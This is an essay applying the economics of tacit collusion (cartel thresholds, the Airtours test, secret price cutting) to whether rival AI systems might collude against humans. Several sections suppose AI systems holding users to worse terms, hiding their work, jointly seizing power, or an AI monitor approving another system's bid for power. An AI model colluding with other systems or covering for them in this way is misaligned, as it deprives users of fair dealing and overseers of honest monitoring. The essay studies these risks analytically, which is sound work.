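# Would rival AI systems collude against humans? The conditions for tacit collusion applied to AI

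## What would it mean for rival AI systems to collude against humans?

In economics, rivals collude when they hold their customers to worse terms than competition would allow. The rivals are usually firms, but AI systems that sell their work to people could be in the same position. Suppose three companies each run an AI system that reviews contracts for small businesses. A review costs 4 dollars in computing, customers will pay up to 10, and there are 300 reviews to do each month. If every system charges 10, each gets about 100 jobs and makes a profit of 600 dollars. Any one of them could charge 9.99 and get all 300 jobs, for a profit of nearly 1,800. But then the other two would cut their prices as well, and the price would soon fall to near 4, leaving almost no profit for anyone. All three do better, at their customers' expense, if none of them cuts its price first.

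Price is the simplest case, but the systems might also compete on how much of their work a customer can inspect, how readily they report their own mistakes, and how little access they need to the customer's accounts. They could all gain if none of them tried to outdo the others on any of these.

Who gains from collusion depends on what the systems pursue. A system that pursues only its owner's profit colludes on the owner's behalf. For a system with goals of its own, the payoff would be whatever serves those goals, perhaps computing power or freedom from oversight. The theory applies to both, as long as each system's choices favour a larger payoff over a smaller one.

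### Collusion with and without an agreement

A cartel is a group of rivals who jointly fix terms they would otherwise compete over. If they do it by talking and agreeing, the collusion is explicit. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers did the colluding themselves and used software only as a tool. They agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

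Tacit collusion produces much the same result as explicit collusion, but without any agreement to bind the rivals. Each rival keeps to terms that are better for it than competition would give, because it expects the others to punish cheating. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) concede in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that the name is a little misleading, since the rivals need never communicate and may be doing nothing that a lawyer would call collusion. They keep the term because economists use it.

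Software blurs the line between explicit and tacit collusion. Rivals who feed confidential data into the same pricing program can exchange information through it without speaking to each other, and the CMA warns that this can be illegal under UK law. A pricing program can also follow a rival's price rises and punish its price cuts with no human contact between the firms. The CMA's most extreme case is advanced AI systems that are told to maximise profit and learn to coordinate, though no human intended it. The word "expects" in the definition can be read loosely enough to cover such cases. A program that has stopped undercutting its rivals because doing so kept losing it money fits the definition, whatever happens inside it.

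### Why the rivals hold back

None of this would work if the three contract reviewers competed only once. In economics, a game is any situation in which each player's best choice depends on the others' choices. A game played once tends to settle at the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Each player's profit there is called the competitive profit. For the contract reviewers, the equilibrium price is 4 and the competitive profit is zero, because at any higher shared price one of them could gain by charging a cent less.

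Zero is specific to this example, where the three products are identical and any system could do all the work. Ivaldi and colleagues distinguish collusion from a market with so few firms that prices stay high even though each firm is simply looking after itself. Likewise, poor terms from a handful of AI systems are evidence of collusion only if they are worse than the terms the same systems would offer if each acted for itself without considering reprisals.

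In a repeated game, the same players play the same game again and again and can respond to what happened before, so a price cut this month can cost money next month. How much that future loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that a payoff is multiplied by for each period of delay. At δ = 0.9, next month's 600 dollars counts as 540 today, and the following month's as 486. Summed over this month and every month after it, holding to the high price is worth 600 / (1 − 0.9), or 6,000 dollars. Cutting the price brings in 1,800 dollars once and nothing afterwards, so the system does better to hold. At δ = 0.5, holding is worth only 1,200 dollars, so the system does better to cut.

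For a firm with ready access to credit, Ivaldi and colleagues give δ as 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate, so a rate of 5% per period makes δ about 0.95. It is much less obvious what would determine δ for an AI system.

### Settling on terms, noticing cheats, punishing them

The members of any cartel must settle on terms, notice when one of them breaks those terms, and punish the violation, whether or not they talk to each other.

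Rivals can settle on terms more easily if they can talk. Without talking, the contract reviewers would still have to converge on whether to charge 10 dollars or 8, and whether to split the work evenly. To do that they need what economists call a focal point, a set of terms that stands out to everyone. Focal points are harder to find when there are more rivals or the rivals are less alike. Theory is weakest here. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that it can show which collusive outcomes would be stable once reached, but is little help in predicting which of them, if any, a given industry will reach. Likewise, showing that collusion among AI systems would be stable is not enough to show that they would reach it.

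Whether rivals notice cheating depends on what they can see. Everybody can see a price on a public website, but not a discount given in private.

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, punishment must cost the cheat more than the cheating brought in, and carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest once the cheating has happened. A plain return to competition always meets the second condition, because each rival would compete anyway once trust had gone, but it may not cost the cheat enough. Rivals can punish more harshly by starting a price war that pushes profits below the competitive level for a while, or by targeting the cheat specifically. In one European case, *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted company's vessels. These harsher methods also cost the punishers money, so they need some longer-run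 reason to use them.

### The Airtours test

European merger law has a short version of all this, which comes from a dispute about package holidays. In April 1999 Airtours, a British tour operator, announced that it planned to buy its competitor First Choice. By the European Commission's figures, four large operators sold about 79% of short-haul foreign package holidays in the United Kingdom at the time, and the merger would have left three. The Commission blocked it. It argued that the remaining three would each offer fewer holidays than customers wanted, which would raise prices. None would expand, because the others might do the same and leave all of them with unsold holidays. The Commission also argued that the several hundred small operators would be too weak to make up the shortfall.

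Airtours went to court. The Court of First Instance, in *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), set out three conditions for a finding that firms could jointly dominate a market in this way (the court is now called the General Court):

- Each firm can see, precisely and quickly enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
- Each has a lasting reason not to depart from it, because the others would retaliate and wipe out the gain.
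- The likely reactions of outsiders, meaning present and future competitors and also customers, would not upset the result.

The Commission lost. Agence Europe (2002) reported in *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* that the Commission had failed to show, among other things, that the three remaining operators would have an incentive to stop competing.

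This list differs from the three jobs of a cartel, which are to reach a coordinated position, detect departures from it and punish them. Airtours itself had asked for proof that the firms could do all three, according to Mondaq's *Court of First Instance annuls Commission decision in the Airtours/First Choice merger*. The Court's conditions cover detection and punishment, largely take the common policy as given, and add a condition about outsiders. It seems sensible to consider all four, since a group that can agree, detect departures and punish them still fails if an outsider serves its customers. *Package deal*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that the Court's conditions rest on basic theory and so help in understanding any collusion, including explicit cartels, not just merger cases.

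The Court noted in its judgment, with the Commission's agreement, that firms need to know not only that coordinating would benefit all of them, but also that the others are in fact doing it. This point deserves more attention from people who worry about AI, because much of the argument about AI systems considers only the shared gain, while the Airtours conditions cover what else is needed.

### From markets to AI systems

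The parts of a price cartel carry over to AI systems roughly as follows.

| In a price cartel | Among rival AI systems |
|---|---|
| Firms | AI systems with different owners or different goals |
| Buyers | The humans who use, employ or oversee them |
| Price | The terms on which the systems work for humans or share control with them |
| Competitive profit | What each system would get if it dealt with humans on its own account |
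| Undercutting | A separate deal with humans: better terms, or information about what the other systems are doing |
| Retaliation | A return to competition, or measures aimed at the system that made the deal |
| Outsiders | New AI systems, systems that will not go along, and humans who can do without either |

AI systems could deviate from collusion in more ways than firms in a market can. A tour operator deviates by selling more holidays. An AI system could deviate by doing better work for the same money, but it could also tell its overseers that another system's safety report is false. People rely on this second kind of deviation when they set one AI system to check another.

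The second row fits least well. Customers in the Airtours case could do little except go without a holiday or book with a smaller company, and they could not alter the large tour operators themselves. People who buy an AI system's work may also own the system, and may be able to inspect it, alter it or switch it off. Their reaction, which the Court put last, could therefore count for much more.

### Two things humans could lose

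Collusion of this kind could cost people two quite different things.

One way collusion could harm people is by worsening the terms of ongoing dealings. People would still hire AI systems and get useful work from them, but they would pay more than they need to, or see less of what the systems are doing, because no system offers better terms. This extends the CMA's worry about prices to other terms. Because the dealings repeat, there is always future business to lose, so the arithmetic for the contract reviewers applies with little change.

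Rival AI systems could also collude by seizing power together, after which humans could no longer bargain. Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, distinguishes cases in which a single AI system could take power from cases that need several, and divides the second group into coordinated and uncoordinated power-seeking. In coordinated power-seeking, the systems work together, either by communicating or by correctly anticipating one another. In uncoordinated power-seeking, they act separately. For example, one company's system goes rogue, people turn to a second company's system for help, and that one goes rogue too, with neither helping the other or expecting help. Humans might lose just as much, but this isn't collusion, because neither system bases its actions on what the other would do.

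Carlsmith also says that anyone who predicts a coordinated seizure has to explain why all the systems needed for it would have goals that make taking power attractive, and how they would be able to coordinate. They must also explain why the seizure would be worthwhile even though systems with different values would have to divide the proceeds and might do better under a lasting arrangement in which humans kept a real share of control. Choosing that arrangement would be a deviation as the table defines it.

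The two losses can overlap. In Carlsmith's example of coordination, an AI monitor recognises another system's bid for power as a problem and approves it anyway. The customer gets bad monitoring, which it could in principle replace with better monitoring from another provider, but the approval may also allow the bid for power to succeed. Still, the colluders' incentives differ in the two cases. The threat of losing future business can keep members of a price cartel from cheating one another because they expect to go on selling to customers. A successful seizure of power would end the AI systems' dealings with humans, so something other than that future business would have to keep them from cheating one another.

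Writers on AI disagree about how likely collusion is. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that very capable systems with clashing goals would still cooperate against humans, as colonisers from enemy nations have done against the people whose land they wanted, because the systems could bargain with each other far faster and more often than with people. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, thinks designers can readily prevent collusion. He lists conditions that make it easier, which would be familiar to an economist: few actors, similar to one another, free to communicate, and making repeated decisions that the others can observe. He argues that designers mostly don't need to create those conditions and often have good practical reasons to create the opposite ones.

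## How few and how patient must the rivals be, and would AI systems be patient?

The three contract reviewers did better by holding their price when the discount factor was 0.9, and by cutting it when the discount factor was 0.5. The critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which none of them gains by cutting, lies between those two values. Economists use it to judge how easy it is to collude in a given market. If it is low, even fairly impatient rivals could collude.

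### Working out the threshold

The usual derivation follows Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). It uses what economists call a trigger strategy, in which each rival keeps to the collusive terms until one deviates, and from then on they all compete.

Write C for the profit each rival makes per period while the collusion lasts, N for its competitive profit, and D for what it makes in the one period when it has broken ranks and the others have not yet reacted. Holding to the terms forever is worth C / (1 − δ). Deviating brings in D at once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN / (1 − δ). So a rival has no reason to deviate as long as

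C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The top of the fraction is what a deviator gains immediately. The bottom is that gain plus C − N, the amount the deviator loses in each later period. If the gain is small compared with the loss, the fraction is small and the rivals need little patience.

For the contract reviewers, C is 600 dollars, D is just under 1,800 and N is zero, so the threshold is two thirds. More generally, when n sellers offer identical goods at the same cost, each gets 1/n of the profit by colluding and nearly all of it by undercutting, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that adding sellers makes collusion harder because each seller has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and a larger part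 of the market to take from the others.

The total profit cancels out of this formula, so sellers who collude on a price of 10 dollars need no more patience than sellers who collude on 7. In this simple model, sellers above the threshold can therefore sustain the full monopoly price, while sellers below it can't sustain any collusive price.

If sellers discount the future only because of interest, collusion requires an interest rate per period of no more than 1/(n − 1) for n sellers. That limit is 100% for two sellers, 50% for three and about 5% for twenty. This condition is easy to meet. A firm that borrows at 10% a year and can change its prices every month faces a rate below 1% per period, so more than a hundred such firms should be able to collude, though hardly anyone would expect them to. For human firms, agreeing on terms and noticing cheats are therefore probably bigger obstacles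 than impatience.

### When a cheat cannot take the whole market

The formula 1 − 1/n assumes that a seller who undercuts by a cent gets every customer. In many markets, sellers instead decide how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz, 2017) recreated this kind of market in a laboratory, with a price of 100 minus total output and a production cost of 16 per unit.

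Two colluders in this market produce 21 units each and earn 882 points each. If one of them cheats, it earns the most by producing 31.5 units, for about 992 points. If both compete, they produce 28 units each and earn 784 points each. The threshold is (992 − 882) / (992 − 784), or 0.53. With n sellers and a price that falls in a straight line as output rises, the same calculation gives a threshold of (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

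| Number of sellers | Threshold when identical goods compete on price | Threshold when sellers choose quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Large groups can collude more easily when sellers compete on quantity rather than price, because a cheat's extra output lowers the price of everything it sells, which limits the temptation to cheat. But quantity competition still leaves sellers some profit, so returning to it is a weaker punishment. With only two sellers, this second effect is slightly stronger. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a teaching chapter on implicit cartels, shows that the patience threshold still climbs towards 1 as the group grows.

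The chapter also relaxes two assumptions. Sellers who are too impatient to sustain the monopoly outcome can produce somewhat more and accept a smaller gain, so quantity competition has no sharp line between full collusion and none. Sellers can also punish a deviation more harshly than by competing. They all flood the market for one period, at a loss, and then go back to colluding. If anyone refuses to join in, the punishment starts again, so it's in each seller's interest to take part. When production costs are low, the threshold under such a scheme is 1 − C/D, or 0.11 for two sellers and 0.44 for five. Harsher punishment doesn't help sellers of identical goods who compete on price. Plain competition already cuts a cheat's profit to zero, and no punishment can push it lower, because the cheat can always stop selling.

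Whether the price model or the quantity model fits AI systems better probably depends on how much spare computing power they have. A contract reviewer with plenty of it could take on all 300 jobs as soon as it undercut the others, since running more copies of a program requires no hiring or training. This is close to the price model. If each company has to book its computing months ahead, a cheat could take only part of the others' business, so the quantity model fits better.

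### Patience, replacement and reaction lags

So far a "period" could have been any length of time. A would-be cheat enjoys its gains only until the others respond, so the natural period is the reaction lag. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of price-fixing by Levenstein and Suslow (2010), writes the discount factor as exp(−rτ), where r is the rate at which a firm discounts the future and τ is the real time between periods. This factor is 1 when rτ is zero and falls towards 0 as rτ grows.

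A firm that might not be around next period has another reason to discount future profits. Ivaldi and colleagues model an innovator who may appear in any period, with probability ρ, and drive the existing firms out of the market. The firms then behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ. The threshold for sustaining collusion is the same if the innovator is one of the colluding firms.

An AI system can disappear in a similar way when its developer replaces it. Let h be the yearly rate of replacement, so that a system's mean life is 1/h years, and let L be the reaction lag in years. If the risk of replacement is the same at every moment, then

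δ = exp(−(r + h)L).

Suppose a system doesn't discount the future for its own sake (r = 0) but has an expected lifetime of only one year (h = 1). The table gives the largest number of such systems that could collude.

| Reaction lag | δ | Most sellers of identical goods | Most sellers under quantity competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.78 | 4 | 12 |
| 30 days | 0.92 | 12 | 44 |
| 1 day | 0.997 | 365 | about 1,450 |

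If rivals sell identical goods, the largest number that can sustain collusion is roughly their mean lifetime divided by the time they take to react when one undercuts the others. With a mean lifetime of one year, that is about four rivals if they react in 90 days and 365 if they react in one day. Fast reactions can therefore make up for a short lifetime. An AI system with an expected lifetime of one year that reacts within three days has about the same discount factor δ as a firm that discounts at 10% a year and reacts monthly.

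This only works if the others see the cheating at once. L is the time from the deviation to the response, so it includes the time it takes to notice. If a system can change its price in a second but learns of a rival's private discount only after three months, its lag is three months. The table also leaves out that reacting faster can mean reacting on worse information.

Buyers can lengthen the lag between cheating and retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion. Holding fewer, larger auctions made each one more tempting to win and made a cheat's rivals wait longer to retaliate.

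Growth has the opposite effect. If the market grows by a fraction g each period, tomorrow's profits are larger than today's, and firms act as if their discount factor were (1 + g)δ. If demand rises by 50% a year, up to seven of the systems with a one-year mean life and a 90-day lag could collude, instead of four. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that European officials still often treat growth as an obstacle to collusion, and suggest this may be because growing markets attract newcomers.

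The formula also treats h as fixed, whatever the system does. But people decide when to replace an AI system, and they might well keep one longer if it offers them better terms than its rivals do. Deviating would then bring a longer life as well as a one-off gain, and the figures in the table would be too high. The figures would still be right if the developer always replaced its systems on schedule, however well they served.

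### Whose future counts?

The right value of h depends on what has to survive. For example, the developer of an AI contract reviewer might release a new version about once a year.

If the system pursues only its owner's profit, replacing it with a new version hardly matters, because the new version goes on earning the same profit for the same company. Its patience then depends on how likely the company is to leave the business and on r, which is roughly the company's cost of borrowing. Such a system would be about as patient as an ordinary firm but would react faster.

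Even so, a system can be less patient than its owner. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, designers usually choose the discount factor. A company that plans to be in business for decades could use a pricing program trained to look only a few steps ahead.

A system that cares only about what it gets while it is running, however, has an h of 1, so the table applies to it as it stands.

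Systems with aims that outlast them fall in between. Suppose a system aims for AI systems in general to face less oversight, and estimates a 90% chance that each new version will share this aim and keep up the arrangement with the rivals. Only one replacement in ten would then end the collusion, so h falls from 1 to 0.1. With a 90-day lag, 41 sellers of identical goods could collude, instead of four.

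That large difference depends on the successor having both the aim and the arrangement. A successor with the same aim but no record of who cheated last month may be unable to tell which rival to punish. Developers also change their systems deliberately, and a trait that makes a system less useful to customers is an obvious one to change. The rivals must believe that the successor will keep to the arrangement, too. If they expect the next version to compete, they have less reason to hold back now.

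Suppose a developer promises to keep the weights of its retired models, meaning the numbers learned in training that make a model what it is. The promise would make a model more patient only if the model expected to be put back to work among the same rivals, or among others who remembered what it had done. While a model is in storage, it does no business, so its rivals cannot punish it by competing with it. And if the developer will keep the weights whatever the model does, the model avoids destruction whether it colludes or deviates, so avoiding destruction gives it no reason to prefer either.

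The value of r is even harder to estimate. One could ask a language model whether it would rather have 100 dollars today or 120 in a year, but a model that learned from human writing might answer as people do, and its answer about money might not apply to computing power or freedom from oversight. The table sets r to zero, which makes collusion easier to sustain. If r were also 1, a 90-day lag would allow collusion between only two sellers of identical goods.

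### A known last day

A system that will be replaced at an unknown time can still collude, as the table shows, but one that knows the date may not be able to.

Suppose all three contract reviewers know that their developers will withdraw them at the end of December. In December they have no later business to lose, so each cuts its price. In November they all know that December will be competitive whatever they do, so cutting prices puts no later profit at risk, and each does so then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the collusion never starts. Game theorists call this backward induction.

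Now suppose that at the end of each month there is a one in ten chance that all three systems are withdrawn. There is always a 90% chance of another month, so holding to the high price is worth 6,000 dollars, the same as when δ was 0.9 for another reason. The systems will certainly be withdrawn one day, but they never know in advance which month will be their last, so they always have possible future profits to lose.

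Uncertainty about the withdrawal date is not enough to sustain collusion if there is a known deadline. If the withdrawal could come at any time but will come by the end of December at the latest, December is the last month for any system that reaches it, and collusion can unravel from there. Developers could therefore disrupt collusion more with a firm retirement date known to everyone than with a short but uncertain life.

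Rivals may still be able to collude if the argument's assumptions fail. Each step assumes that every system is sure the others will reason all the way back, and a little doubt about that can keep collusion going for a while. The argument also assumes that the rivals can compete in only one way once collusion ends. If there are two ways, and one is worse for everybody, the rivals can threaten each other with the worse one even near the end.

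Collusion can also survive if the rivals retire at different times. Suppose one of the three reviewers will leave in December and the other two expect to continue. The two could keep charging 10 dollars that month and let the leaver take all 300 jobs at 9.99, provided it had charged 10 dollars until then. In November the leaver would be choosing between 600 dollars now with nearly 1,800 in December, and nearly 1,800 now with nothing in December. If it doesn't discount December's profit much, it will keep charging 10 dollars in November. The other two give up a month's profit to sustain the arrangement, which is worth it to them if enough business lies ahead. However, this arrangement is quite elaborate for rivals to reach without talking.

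### Numbers and patience in the laboratory

Economists can set the number of sellers and the discount factor directly in laboratory markets, and they find much less collusion there than the thresholds imply.

Feinberg and colleagues recruited students at American University in 2015 and 2016 and had them play the quantity game described above, in 85 markets of two, three or four sellers. The students earned about 40 dollars on average for an hour and a half. In some early sessions, a die roll determined whether play continued after a minimum number of rounds, with a 67% chance of another round each time. In later sessions, the experimenters stopped play after 7 to 12 rounds without announcing the end in advance. In some of the two-seller markets, they also shrank the payoffs by 10% each round. Even a discount factor of 0.67 is above the threshold for two, three or four sellers, so in theory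 all of these groups could have colluded.

Few sellers colluded. In the two-seller markets without shrinking payoffs, full collusion would give a total output of 42 and competition would give 56. The average was 54.4, only about a tenth of the way from competition to collusion. Markets with three sellers averaged 62.3, where competition would give 63. Output therefore rose with the number of sellers by about as much as it would if everyone were competing. Shrinking the payoffs raised output in the two-seller markets by about one unit, which was not statistically significant.

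In the last several sessions, the instructions even told the students which choices would earn the most for all of them together and warned that aggressive play would probably provoke the others. This made little difference, perhaps partly because ten rounds is not much time to build trust. Colluding also earned little more than competing, since two colluders made 88 cents each per round and two competitors made 78.

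Other experiments have found more collusion, but mostly in very small groups. Feinberg and colleagues cite 2004 work by Huck and others that found tacit collusion unlikely with as few as four sellers. They also describe a 2015 experiment by Roux and Thöni that found the same in the usual case, where punishment hits everyone. But in that experiment, larger groups could collude if they could punish only the cheater. AI systems that could single out one rival might therefore collude in larger groups than the usual experiments suggest.

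Patience has a clearer effect in some of these studies. In a 1993 experiment with two sellers, Feinberg and Husted found the most collusion when payoffs kept their value and the least when they shrank quickly, though the differences were not large. A 2016 study by Fréchette and Yuksel compared shrinking payoffs with an equivalent chance that the game would end. People cooperated less when the payoffs shrank, even though δ is the same in both cases. If AI systems respond the same way, it would be a mistake to add r and h as though they were interchangeable.

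### What real cartels add

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys many studies of cartels outside the laboratory and concludes that many cartels survive. The profit from colluding tempts members to cheat, but it also gives them a reason to find ways of holding together. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger, so Levenstein and Suslow regard cartel survival as an empirical question.

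Their later work covers 81 international cartels, all convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, and just under a tenth broke up within two years. The cartels had 7.4 members on average, and the largest, in shipping, had 35. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Those with known dates lasted 6.15 years on average, and the typical cartel had about five members.

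Cartels of five or seven members are larger than the groups that usually manage to collude in the laboratory, though still within the thresholds. Even thirty-five sellers of identical goods need a δ of only 0.97, and a firm that discounts at 10% a year is that patient if it can react within about three and a half months. Cartels can probably be larger than the student groups because their members talk. Eighty per cent of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and many of the larger ones relied on a trade association. Cartel members could agree on terms in a meeting, while the students had to do so by trial and error.

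Few of the cartels ended because a member cheated. Nearly 80% of the 81 ended when the authorities intervened, though in some of those cases a member had reported the cartel. About a sixth broke up earlier, either because of cheating or because outside producers had grown too large. Levenstein and Suslow count only six in which cheating was the main cause, and even those lasted 7.7 years on average. One of the six, in aluminium phosphide, collapsed after eleven months when a producer charged far less than the agreed price. In many other cartels, members cheated occasionally but the cartel continued.

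Actual punishment was also rare. Only 19% of the cartels carried one out, and those that did were more likely to break up. This is consistent with the theory, because with perfect information the threat alone keeps everyone in line, so a cartel that has to punish its members is already in trouble.

The two studies disagree about patience. In the international sample, changes in the market interest rate had no noticeable effect on how long cartels lasted, but it did matter whether a member was close to bankruptcy. A firm that may not exist next year has little to fear from a price war, and its stronger rivals may prefer to drive it out rather than collude with it. In the US sample, high real interest rates made cartels significantly more likely to break up, while the measures of financial weakness had no significant effect. Levenstein and Suslow suggest two reasons for the difference. Interest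 rates varied much more over the longer period covered by the US study, and in that study they had to estimate financial weakness from other firms in the same industry, since most cartel members were private companies that published no accounts.

The bankruptcy result seems more useful for AI, even though it comes from only one of the two samples. It suggests that collusion depends on the patience of the least patient member. Even if every other system in a group is expected to run for years, collusion could break down because one system's developer is about to retire it or is running out of money.

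The evidence on how few the rivals must be is thin. Feinberg and colleagues report that the study of 81 cartels found that the number of members had no significant effect on how long a cartel lasted. They also cite a study of 52 older international cartels in which only market concentration clearly mattered, and cartels in more concentrated markets lasted longer. Another study of US cases from 1963 to 1972 found that almost 80% of the conspiracies had ten or fewer firms.

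All of these samples contain only cartels that were caught, which could easily hide an effect of the number of firms. If twenty firms try to collude and fail within a month, they are unlikely to attract a prosecutor, so the large cartels on record are the ones that had some special advantage, such as an active trade association. The same bias makes cartels look longer-lived than they are. The samples may also miss most of the smallest groups, because two or three firms in a concentrated industry might keep prices high without ever meeting, which would leave prosecutors little to find. These groups are the closest human parallel to AI systems that collude tacitly.

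## What happens when a rival can cheat in secret?

The thresholds for patience apply when rivals are certain to learn of a deviation eventually. Often they aren't, because a firm can cheat by offering discounts in private.

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (an oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers), Stigler (1964) made secret cheating the central problem of collusion. He assumed that rivals would like to collude and asked why they often fail. In his account, colluders have to enforce their terms, and enforcement depends mostly on information. A cartel that detects price cuts slowly or incompletely can either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that cheating brings in little, or limit itself to the parts of the market it can police.

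### How rivals find out

Rivals may simply hear about a price cut, for instance from a customer who wants them to match it. Let p be the probability that some rival hears of any one secret offer. Each offer stays secret with probability 1 − p, so if a seller makes n offers, the probability that at least one of them comes out is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even if each secret offer has only a 1% chance of being discovered, a seller that makes 100 of them has a 63.4% chance of being discovered at least once, and one that makes 1,000 has a 99.996% chance. Stigler remarked that nobody had yet invented a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without any rival noticing.

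Under this formula, whether cheating is profitable depends heavily on the size of the customers. At δ = 0.9, each of the three contract reviewers would lose future profits worth 5,400 dollars today if it set off a permanent return to competition. By slightly undercutting the others, it could take their 200 jobs and gain almost 1,200 dollars. If 200 small businesses each order one review, it has to make 200 secret offers. Its chance of discovery is then 87% and its expected loss is about 4,700 dollars, so cheating is unprofitable. If one large company orders all 200 reviews, it needs to make only one offer. Its chance of discovery is then 1% and its expected loss is 54 dollars, far less than the gain.

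Stigler therefore predicted that collusion would often work against small buyers even where it failed against large ones. Sellers might keep to the agreed price for hundreds of small shops while secretly cutting it for the big chains.

Patience can make up for poor detection to some extent. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, extend the usual threshold to the case where rivals notice a deviation only with some probability q. If D, C and N are again the profits from deviating, colluding and competing, collusion needs

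δ ≥ (D − C) / ((D − C) + q(C − N)).

For the contract reviewers, the threshold rises from two thirds to 0.80 when q, the chance of discovery, is one half, and to 0.995 when q is 1%. A firm that discounts the future at 5% a year and reacts monthly has a δ of about 0.996, so in theory even a 1% chance of discovery would deter it from cheating. However, the formula covers only rivals who miss some cheating, not those who suspect cheating when there has been none, and patience helps much less with that second problem.

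### Watching customers move

A secret discount is pointless unless it wins customers, so rivals can also look for cheating by watching whether customers switch sellers. Stigler defined perfect collusion as a state in which no buyer changes seller voluntarily. In practice some customers always switch for minor reasons, so a seller has to judge whether it is losing more of them than chance would explain.

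Suppose three sellers share 100 customers, about 33 each, and each customer has a 90% chance of staying with its usual seller in any round of buying. Even if no one cheats, each seller loses an average of 3.3 customers per round. Stigler assumed that a seller becomes suspicious when its losses are more than one standard deviation (a measure of how far results usually stray by chance) above the average. Here that means losing more than about five customers. The seller blames a particular rival only if that rival has also gained unusually many of those customers, again by one standard deviation. Stigler estimated that both happen together by chance about one time in ten.

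Under these rules, a cheat can take about two extra customers from each rival before anyone suspects it. The gain from each rival equals 6% of the cheat's average sales, for a total of 12%. Stigler calculated the per-rival percentage for many kinds of market, including those below. The last column multiplies it by the number of rivals.

| Sellers | Customers in the market | Chance that a customer stays | Undetected gain from each rival | Gain from all rivals |
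|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 90% | 14.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 100 | 90% | 6.0% | 12% |
| 3 | 400 | 90% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 3 | 100 | 70% | 9.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 5.4% | 49% |

Cheating is easier to spot when there are more customers, because chance movements in sales average out, and harder to spot when customers are less loyal. The number of sellers barely changes how much a cheat can secretly take from each rival, so a cheat with nine rivals can gain more in total by taking a little from each. This is a second reason large groups find it hard to collude, separate from the patience they need.

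Sellers can reduce the gain from cheating by comparing records. If the nine honest sellers in the last row pool their figures, the cheat's gain falls from about 49% to about 29%. But Stigler pointed out that one member of the pool may be the cheat.

New customers make cheating harder to detect, because rivals have no earlier sales to them that they could notice losing. If ten new customers arrive each round in the market with three sellers and 100 established customers, a cheat can win an extra 8% of its sales from them, more than it can safely take from either rival. Growth otherwise helps colluders, but it also helps hide cheating when it comes from new customers.

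Colluders can avoid much of the guesswork about whether a rival is cheating by dividing up the customers. If each buyer is assigned to one seller, any buyer's switch to another seller suggests cheating. Stigler thought fixing market shares worked even better, because a seller that has used up its share gains nothing by cutting its price. But sellers must then inspect each other's output, which he noted can be costly or ineffective for services, and most of what AI systems sell is a service.

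Stigler also predicted that collusion would hold best against buyers who correctly and fully report the prices they are offered, especially governments that open sealed bids in public and name each bidder. He expected it to do badly where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction. A company that commissions a single office block has no history of buying from particular contractors, so a contractor that loses the job can't tell from the loss whether a rival cheated.

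He called his own evidence fairly favourable but not strong. Some of it came from American steel prices in 1939, when buyers of hot-rolled sheets paid on average 8.3% less than the list price. The official study he used found that very large buyers received bigger reductions than small ones. A seller that secretly cuts its price and the customer that gets the cut both gain from keeping quiet. One company that bought over 2% of the country's hot- and cold-rolled sheets refused to reveal its prices to protect its suppliers.

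### Price wars that nobody caused

Stigler didn't specify what sellers do once they suspect cheating. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, illustrate the difficulty with six sellers and 60 buyers who each pick a seller every week by rolling a die. Each seller averages ten sales a week but, by chance alone, makes fewer than eight in about one week in five. A seller that starts a price war after every bad week will wreck a profitable arrangement even when no one has cheated, but one that never retaliates lets its rivals cheat unpunished.

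*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models sellers who each choose how much to produce and can't see what the others produce. Everyone sees the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand that nobody can observe. A low price could therefore mean that customers wanted less or that someone secretly produced more.

The sellers settle on a trigger price and the length of a price war. While the market price stays above the trigger, each seller produces its restricted share. When the price falls below the trigger, they all produce the competitive amount for that fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime. Then they collude again until the price next falls below the trigger.

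A seller that produces a little extra makes more money now but also makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. The arrangement is stable if the extra profit is no greater than the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

Cheating is unprofitable, so nobody cheats. Every seller can work this out, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand was the cause. They start a price war anyway, because if they didn't, secret overproduction would carry no risk and they would all start doing it. No single seller gains by staying out of the war, since the war is only ordinary competition.

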